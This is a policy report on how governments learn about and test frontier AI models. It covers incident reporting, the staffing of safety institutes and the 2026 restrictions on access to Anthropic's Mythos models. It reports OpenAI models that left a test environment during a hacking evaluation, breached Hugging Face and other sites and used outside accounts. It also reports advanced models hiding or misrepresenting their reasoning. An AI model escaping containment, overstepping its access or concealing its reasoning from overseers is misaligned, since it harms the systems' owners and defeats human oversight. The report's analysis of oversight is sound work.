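In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. It announced the attack on 16 July, according to TechCentral.ie. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and that they had left a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. One of them was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

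Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, said of the OpenAI incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). This was true of lawmakers but not of every official in Brussels, because OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers under the AI Act (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, passed on what OpenAI had published. Its *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) came out on 31 July, three days after the company updated its account.

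That update was necessary because OpenAI had found, after the first account, that the models had also used accounts on four other services. In August, Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, the public learned of two episodes from May, before the Hugging Face attack. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a German website. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems episode.

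A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident with the AI Office (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the incident involving the German website. Euractiv says it did not, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. The spokesperson may have meant the report about Hugging Face. What the law requires developers to report is a separate question, and in December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

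Many more cases remain private. In September, Mills reported that the two companies and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken troubling steps. That number includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. But the cases already public included a breach of an Australian government website and attempts on American ones. A government that hears of such an incident promptly can search its logs, change passwords and warn hospitals or power companies, while one that hears months later can do little more than assess the damage.

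### Usage records and plans for release

Where a model runs determines who can see how people use it. A developer can study the conversations in its own app but not those on AWS's Bedrock. IBM and Writer told the index's researchers that they lack information from the businesses that deploy their models. None of the 13 companies publishes detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic has disclosed the most about usage, with a study of a million conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks that people give Claude.

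A government could use regional totals to see how far its schools and hospitals rely on a model that nobody formally bought, and to plan for an outage. Records of misuse would help the police and security services. A government has a much weaker claim to the conversations themselves, because they would let it read its citizens' questions. The index also includes a request for companies to name a model's five largest government contracts. Another ministry could use that list to prepare for its own negotiations.

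Executives know what they intend to release and when, though they may change their minds. Nine of the 13 companies publish some kind of roadmap, and seven describe the stages a release goes through. A developer's home government can learn more. According to a July headline carried in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was to brief American officials on the next wave of models. With advance notice of a model that is good at hacking, a government could get critical systems patched before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic did publicise Mythos's jump in hacking ability before releasing the model, although a warning is less useful to a government that cannot try the model. Notice of a planned release would also keep a ministry from building a service on a model about to be replaced.

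### When secrecy is justified

Some of this information would be dangerous if it leaked. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers have good reason to hide how they protect the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that describing a company's monitoring could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, evade it.

One solution is for developers to share different information with different recipients. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell only governments about training runs and commercial plans, but share test results, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry. Recipients, including governments, should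 be able to keep the information secret, understand it, act on it and stay impartial. Sending reports to a small state that cannot protect them would be risky, however much it needs the information.

Companies also claim secrecy where the case for it is weaker. For 27 of the index's 100 questions, Anthropic's entry repeats the same statement that the information is proprietary. Yet eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, describe in general terms how they guard their weights, and Wan and colleagues judge that this weakens security little, if at all. IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer can answer nearly every question and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, whose methods are worth far more to competitors. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes the wide spread of scores mainly to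 how much each company cares about transparency.

### Facts that nobody has

OpenAI withholds how much computing it used to train a given model. The company could look this up, and a government with enough authority could make it do so. Third parties hold other facts. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, and the index gives the developer credit for admitting this and naming the company that knows.

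Developers are often unsure about their own models. When independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, the company replied that it could not confirm this. Altman conceded in September that the company's review of past incidents had gone more slowly than it wanted. A tester from METR, an outside evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses the company had not known about. In these cases the developer had access to the evidence but had not yet found or understood it.

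Other questions, such as how a model will behave in a situation unlike any test, are even harder because no existing record contains the answer. Researchers used to rely on models to write out their reasoning, but people who spoke to Mills said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide it or give a misleading version. Some at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, while other executives and safety researchers doubt that any company can prevent all such behaviour. Barnett thinks the field understands AI development too poorly to predict when governments would lose the ability to restrain it.

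A government needs to know why it lacks a piece of information, because the remedy depends on the reason. If a developer is withholding a fact, the government can demand it. If the evidence is in the company's logs but nobody has examined it, the government can ask the company to search them or to let officials do so. If nobody knows, a disclosure rule will produce only the developer's best guess, and the government has to pay for research, require new experiments or limit how it uses the model in the meantime. A developer may also find it convenient to say that nobody knows when it has not looked. In July, a careful search of OpenAI's records could have turned up the four extra accounts sooner, but no search of them could have established whether the company's next model would try something similar.

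## How much technical expertise do governments have?

A government that wants information from a developer needs people who can write the demand and judge the answer. If nobody knows the answer yet, it needs people who can run the experiment to find out. Britain employs more than a hundred such people in a single institute. The US and EU teams are smaller, and most governments have nothing comparable.

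### The main testing and enforcement bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report DSIT (2026) published in July. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave the same round number of experts in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. That number excludes the institute's policy and operations staff. The number of models tested is a poor measure of the depth of the work, because a quick check of one model's safeguards and a months-long study of another each count as one.

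The AI Security Institute receives £66 million per financial year, according to its website. This figure probably predates September 2026, because the undated page still lists Jade Leung as chief technology officer and does not mention the vice-chair post announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute also has priority access to public supercomputing worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in total, not per year.

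The American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by autumn 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, calculates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

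The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in the 2027 fiscal year, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That would be 80% more than the $15 million and more than double the centre's regular appropriation, which excludes the temporary loan.

The European Union's AI Office is bigger overall, but it does much besides testing. A Commission official put its staff at 145 at the end of July 2026, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Earlier in the year, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of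 European Commission's AI Office*). A few departures or a different way of counting vacancies would explain the small difference between the safety team figures. An outside estimate that only about 35 people work on enforcement is close to the official figure for the compliance team.

| | Staff | Money | Hold over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical (July 2026) | £66 million a year (about 2025–26) | Developers' consent |
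| US centre | Under a third of the UK institute's (mid-2026) | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | Developers' consent |
| EU AI Office | 145, of whom 38 in AI safety (July 2026) | Part of the EU budget, with 38 more posts proposed for 2027 | Legal powers since August 2026 |

The AI Office therefore has the strongest legal powers but far fewer people working on safety than the British institute, which has no legal powers. Narayan told an audience in London about an early case of this mismatch. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Office's task is much easier in one respect, because few companies train frontier models. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that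 the office should concentrate its staff on those companies.

IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups Japan's institute with the British and American ones. All three are technical bodies that focus on evaluations and have no regulatory powers. Other governments built theirs inside existing organisations. Singapore gave the role to a university research centre, and South Korea placed its institute within a state electronics laboratory in 2024. India announced a hub in 2025 that would divide research among universities and other partners. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of institutes in 2024, but membership does not itself provide technical staff. Headcounts at these bodies are hard to compare because a small core team may borrow specialists from its host, and some evaluators may be academics who spend only one day a week on testing.

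### Expertise that nobody has to heed

A government can employ good evaluators and still make decisions without them. People in Washington widely regard the US centre's technical staff as among the strongest in the federal government, according to Transformer. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. No law requires federal agencies or developers to listen to it. The British institute has no legal authority either, but its staff work more closely with senior decision-makers. Leung, for instance, was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

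In June the administration also stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of this order. The budget request before Congress at the time included $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The order also hurts other governments, which can read published American evaluations for free.

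The centre's independence had weakened further by November. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, describes a "tiny" division with no permanent leader. Closer contact with the White House could give the evaluators more influence over decisions but also discourage them from reporting unwelcome results.

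The documents that accompanied GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none, according to a comparison by Transformer. This fits with the difference in funding, but the evidence is imperfect because the companies wrote the documents and the American testers may have reported their findings in confidence.

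### What developers can spend

The leading developers each employ thousands of people, and their spending far exceeds these public budgets. Congress appropriated no more for the US centre in 2026 than IBM spent on its small Granite model. Anthropic's copyright settlement would fund the centre at that level for a century.

The British Treasury's October package includes a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to it in credits for using their models, three times the AI Security Institute's annual budget. Credits cost a developer less than their face value because they are valued at the list price of its own product. Even so, the laboratory, which is meant to protect the public from biological threats, will depend on two of the companies whose models might increase those threats.

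These comparisons exaggerate the gap because developers spend most of their money on computing and on building and selling products, none of which an evaluator needs. It is fairer to compare governments with developers' own safety and testing teams. But those teams can examine a model throughout its training and ask the engineers who built it why it behaves as it does, and a government can't get that access by spending more.

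### Why governments struggle to hire

Technical salaries quickly use up a small budget. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, assuming a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. At that rate, the US centre's $15 million would pay for 43 people and nothing else. The 2027 request includes 34 new AI posts at the centre's parent agency, and these would use about $12 million of a $17 million increase.

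Even the top of the pay scale is too low to attract the most sought-after people. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are very rare, but a single one would have funded the US centre for more than six years. IFP thinks the centre will have to pay senior researchers and team leaders above the normal cap, which American law allows through special pay categories. IFP also suggests borrowing staff from other agencies and creating a foundation through which companies and charities could fund fellowships. If developers funded the fellowships, however, the evaluators would owe their positions to the firms they were testing.

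Some of the work also involves state secrets. The US centre would draw on classified intelligence to find out whether foreign models contain backdoors or how rival states use AI. Testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons relies on expertise in other departments. Staff on such projects usually need a security clearance, which can take months and is often closed to foreign citizens. Many of the world's best AI researchers would be foreign citizens in any country that hired them.

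Politics, as well as money and clearances, can keep governments from hiring the experts they need. In April 2026 Collin Burns, previously a respected researcher at Anthropic, became head of the centre. The White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Governments need people who have worked at a frontier developer, since few others have seen how such a company operates, but a candidate's former employer can make them politically unacceptable.

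Britain took a different approach and set up its institute "like a startup in the government". Its scientific leaders previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their presence is probably the main reason it grew so fast, because good researchers attract others. IAPS notes that critics of the early institutes worry about their impartiality, given such close ties to industry. But testers who helped build such models also know where to look for faults.

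Politicians in both American parties have backed a larger budget for the centre. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, says it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). FedScoop also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has agreed that it could use more resources. In June, members of the House Science Committee tried to write a much larger sum into a bill, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million.

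### The rising cost of a good test

IFP estimates that a limited version of the US centre, testing new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, would cost $26 million a year. The centre would need $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. IFP wants the government to spend more, so it has a reason to make the full version look attractive, but it based its figures on interviews with evaluation organisations and a comparison with the British institute's staffing.

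Much of the expense of testing a model comes after the questions are written. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again, so evaluators have to experiment with different scaffolding to find out what the model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, because the score can overstate or understate its ability. The model may have found the answer by trying everything, or it may have failed only because the question was faulty.

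Computing adds to the cost of evaluating models. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It urged readers always to consider how much computing was used to produce an estimate of cyber risk.

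A tester with a small budget can miss a capability that a better-funded attacker would find. Suppose a model can break into a test network in one attempt out of fifty, and each attempt is independent. A tester who pays for ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and will probably report that the network held. Someone who pays for 200 attempts has a 98% chance. The second test costs twenty times as much, but a criminal group or a hostile intelligence service might be willing to pay for it. This calculation simplifies real attempts, since a model may also need a longer run, in which it can recover from its mistakes, rather than more short ones.

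IFP's $84 million budget includes a little under $6 million for computing, which IFP sets at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. That will not cover much testing if thorough tests keep getting more expensive. IFP also expects a set of tests to last for many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic, because a test stops being useful once every new model passes it.

Private companies can supply some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks intended to help government agencies, through a partnership with the US centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). This saves public money, but Meta, which develops its own models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025. The centre would need enough staff of its own to check such a test before relying on it.

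### Ministries without a testing body

A thorough test of an AI model costs a small country as much as a large one. A ten-person team at American prices would cost $3.5 million a year, excluding computing. Salaries are lower in most countries, but qualified engineers can often emigrate or work remotely for a foreign company. For many small and low-income states, a national testing institute would be a poor use of money.

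Such states still need someone to read the contract before a minister signs it and to keep up with the terms afterwards. The terms for Claude, for example, are spread across several pages of AWS and Anthropic documentation, and they change. This work takes a careful lawyer and an engineer who understands cloud services, but neither has to be an AI researcher.

A small state can save drafting effort by copying a foreign law such as the EU's AI Act, but it would not gain a staff like the 145 people who work at the EU's AI Office. Some of the copied duties would still be useful, for example if they gave courts something to apply after an accident. Others, such as a requirement to send technical reports to the ministry, would achieve little unless somebody there could understand them.

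International meetings also take up staff time. IFP expects that even a US centre with $26 million a year could spare only a small team for international standards bodies. In a ministry where one official handles all digital policy, nobody reads contracts or drafts rules during the week that official spends at a summit. If the official stays home, the country has to work from texts that larger delegations negotiated.

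The usual international rankings do not measure governments' technical expertise well. The United Nations' E-Government Development Index, published every two years, combines the level of education, the quality of telecommunications and the range of public services online. A country that buys a good web portal from a foreign company can score well on online services even if no official understands how the portal works. The education measure gives a rough idea of how many people a government might recruit, but not how many work for it. It would be more useful to count the officials who have negotiated a cloud contract, or to record how many months key posts stay empty.

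### Do capable states see more failures?

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a more capable government can notice less of what goes wrong with AI. The title refers to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide, but the officials who chose which documents reached them and drafted their replies acquired much of the real power. Niu sees a similar danger when AI systems search the files and draft decisions that a civil servant only approves. An efficient digital administration might also absorb its mistakes internally, so that the public never hears of them.

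To see whether the idea was plausible, Niu assembled yearly data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported failures, contained any incident for a country in a given year. Niu related this to the country's score for online services in the UN index one year earlier:

chance of a recorded incident = country's baseline + yearly trend − 1.004 × online services score

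The baseline removes fixed differences between countries, so the estimate compares each country with itself over time. A rise of 0.1 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database records any incident. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% (standard error 0.498).

A second model, a conditional logit, gave a coefficient of −6.337 with a standard error of 3.190, which does pass the 5% significance threshold. It implies that a rise of 0.1 roughly halves the odds of a recorded incident. But this method can use only countries that had some years with incidents and some without, which left six countries and 48 observations. Niu also found no clear relationship between online services and the number of incidents per million people (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.124). These results fit the idea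 that digital administration affects whether any failures become public more than it affects how many do.

Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" because it can show only that the data are compatible with the theory. The database records what journalists and others report, so a year with no incidents may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody found out. A government that fixes its problems looks the same in these figures as one that hides them. Niu cites two cases in which highly digital states did serious harm for a long time before the public understood it: Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. These cases show that a lack of reported incidents can be misleading, but two cases are too few to establish how often it is.

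The statistics are fragile for other reasons too. Standard errors tend to be too small when a study has only ten countries, and the problem is worse with six. The UN updates its index every second year, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would. A steady yearly trend cannot capture the sudden increase in AI use, and in press attention to it, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

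All ten countries are rich, so the estimates cannot be applied to states with weak administrations. A poor state may have a clean record simply because no regulator or newspaper there has the staff to investigate. The online services score measures how a government deals with its citizens, so a country could do very well on it without employing anyone able to test a frontier model.

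## Who decides which governments may use the most advanced models?

A government with excellent testers may still lack access to the models it wants to test. In 2026 many governments had no access to Claude Mythos, a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. At first Anthropic chose who could use them, and in June the US government took over part of that decision.

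### Anthropic picks its partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Selected organisations would instead use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

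The company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it, had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used in many firewalls, for 27 years.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its findings within a week of the announcement. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best.

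Most other European governments knew much less. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico spoke to, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The Decoder attributes the difference to expertise, because Britain had a testing body that could deal with Anthropic as a technical equal and the EU did not.

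The European Commission tried for weeks to get access to the model. On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Parliament had also invited Anthropic, which declined because of the short notice.

OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to a new model that, like Anthropic's Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the company's talks with Brussels, made the offer. The Commission welcomed it and said it would like something similar from Anthropic, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Competition between developers can therefore help a government get access that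 it has no power to demand. But the Commission could not learn what Mythos was able to do by testing OpenAI's model.

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that it had enough computing power and was discussing additional users with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this resulted from several weeks of work with the US government and others.

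European officials therefore could not easily tell whether they had to wait because Anthropic was being cautious, because the White House had objected, or for both reasons. This also made it hard to know whom to persuade.

### The order of 12 June

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, an update for vetted partners, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for the general public. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

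*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export particular products. Legal commentators said the United States had never before enforced export controls against the use of a running model, as opposed to shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The United States had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software as an export, so the order's legal basis was open to doubt.

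Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

| Model | Intended users | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Selected organisations | Some early users kept it |
| Mythos 5 (June) | A small group of vetted partners | Off for everyone, then back for over 100 US institutions from 26 June |
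| Fable 5 (June) | The general public | Off for everyone, then back worldwide on 1 July |

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem. But more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at companies including Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to drop the restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The government published no criteria for its decision, so allied governments had little information beyond Anthropic's account.

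The two firms that confirmed they still had Mythos Preview, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, are both American (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Britain had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch but did not get an exemption for doing so, and a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected to lift the restrictions for all countries or for none. After spending the spring negotiating with Anthropic, the Commission also took its case to the White House.

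The US government eased its restrictions for American users first. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 did not return to everyone who had been due to receive it. Anthropic was still working with the government on access for partners abroad, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026).

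It is unclear why officials changed their minds. Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards, which may have addressed the original concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met Trump at the G7 summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)).

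Foreign governments were lucky in June that Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. The order therefore also hurt American companies, which then pressed for its withdrawal. If developers learn to check nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer people with influence in Washington would object.

### What ENISA had and lost

The evidence suggests that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost an offer of access to Mythos in June and had not yet used the model, although some accounts list it among the users that lost access. Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how to secure access on the European side (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).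 An agency official confirmed that ENISA did not yet have active access, according to it-daily's *Access to Offensive AI Model*.

On 18 June, six days after the American order, ENISA and Anthropic were still due to discuss the arrangements. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* says Anthropic had offered access. A week later, the same outlet listed ENISA among the organisations the order had "cut off", although it also reported that Anthropic had only been in talks to give the agency access.

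ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and more than three months after the offer. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it.

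ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that nobody has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. The configuration matters because testing a model with its safeguards on may reveal little about what it could do without them.

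The American order explains only part of the delay. The Commission and Anthropic spent months on the terms, and ENISA had to prepare for secure access. The Commission and its research centre are now developing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which might speed up the next case. The EU gained power to enforce its AI rules on 2 August, but the Commission has not said whether that helped to persuade Anthropic.

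No public source appears to confirm that the AI Office itself has obtained Mythos. OpenAI shared an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. ENISA's findings may reach the AI Office, but ENISA's role is to help Europe defend its networks. The AI Office has to judge whether a developer is meeting its legal duties, which may require tests that ENISA has no reason to run.

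### Britain loses its early look

Britain lost some of its access around the time ENISA gained access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations received it before release. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

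Later that month, reports emerged that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Analysts disagreed about what Mythos 5.1 meant for Britain. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "unserious" for a British AI strategy to rely on the country's AI Security Institute beyond the next two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The government pointed out that the AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought everyone stood to lose, since the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

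The institute's skill at testing probably helped it get Mythos Preview in April, and it was just as skilled in September. But a developer or its home state can have reasons to withhold a model that outweigh the value of good testing. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

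### What an excluded government could not do

A government without Mythos could still benefit by installing updates to OpenBSD and the other programs that Anthropic described, because their makers had already fixed the flaws. But nobody supplies such updates for software that a ministry has written for itself, such as a system for paying benefits. Using Mythos to find flaws in that software requires access to both the ministry's code and the model. An excluded government could use weaker models, as many companies did, but had no way to know what Mythos would have found.

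Anthropic's claims were also difficult to check. For many unrepaired flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Anyone who later receives the description can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had that text in April. Until then, the hash reveals nothing about the flaw. This is a sensible precaution against attackers, but European officials had to take the most alarming findings on trust.

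They did have the British results, which were public. Sioli told Parliament that her office's own analysis showed "significant capabilities", but the office had no access to the model, so it presumably relied on evidence from others. An agency that relies on others' evidence cannot choose the tests. For instance, the British institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and a German or Spanish agency worried about its own defences had no way to find out.

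The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems European banks use every day, while no European institution could see the findings. JPMorganChase was among Anthropic's first partners, so an American bank could examine its systems with a model that the European Central Bank, which supervises its European competitors, had never used. A supervisor with access could have tested common banking software, decided which weaknesses were urgent, and told banks how quickly to act.

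The value of such advice is easy to exaggerate. After its tests, the AI Security Institute recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough activity logs, all of which an agency could have recommended without Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same parliamentary hearing that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday" and that companies were successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. Exclusion probably harmed governments most in the first months, when Mythos's users knew of serious flaws that had no repair yet.

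### Reactions abroad

The June order alarmed governments that had paid little attention to who was in Project Glasswing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and spoke of the "model risk" that arises when critical infrastructure depends on one provider. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said national security now depended on AI capability.

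Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the order amounted to a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI. The French AI and Digital Council called the order the first real use of a "kill switch" that people had often warned about. The council thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting was unlikely, but it did not rule out smaller ones.

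A calmer commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rightly pointed out that customers lost two models but kept the rest of Anthropic's service, and that the dependence was not unique to Europe. The order also applied to all foreigners, which made it an odd tool for pressuring any one country.

Confidence did not return when access was restored. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They think the problem is worse for AI because allies depend on promises from private companies as well as from a government.

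### Was it right to restrict access?

One argument for restricting Mythos is that attackers could use it to find the same flaws as defenders. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, criminals could have searched for flaws before anyone repaired them. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

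Evidence from the summer suggests that this time was short. In July the British and American institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish such a test.

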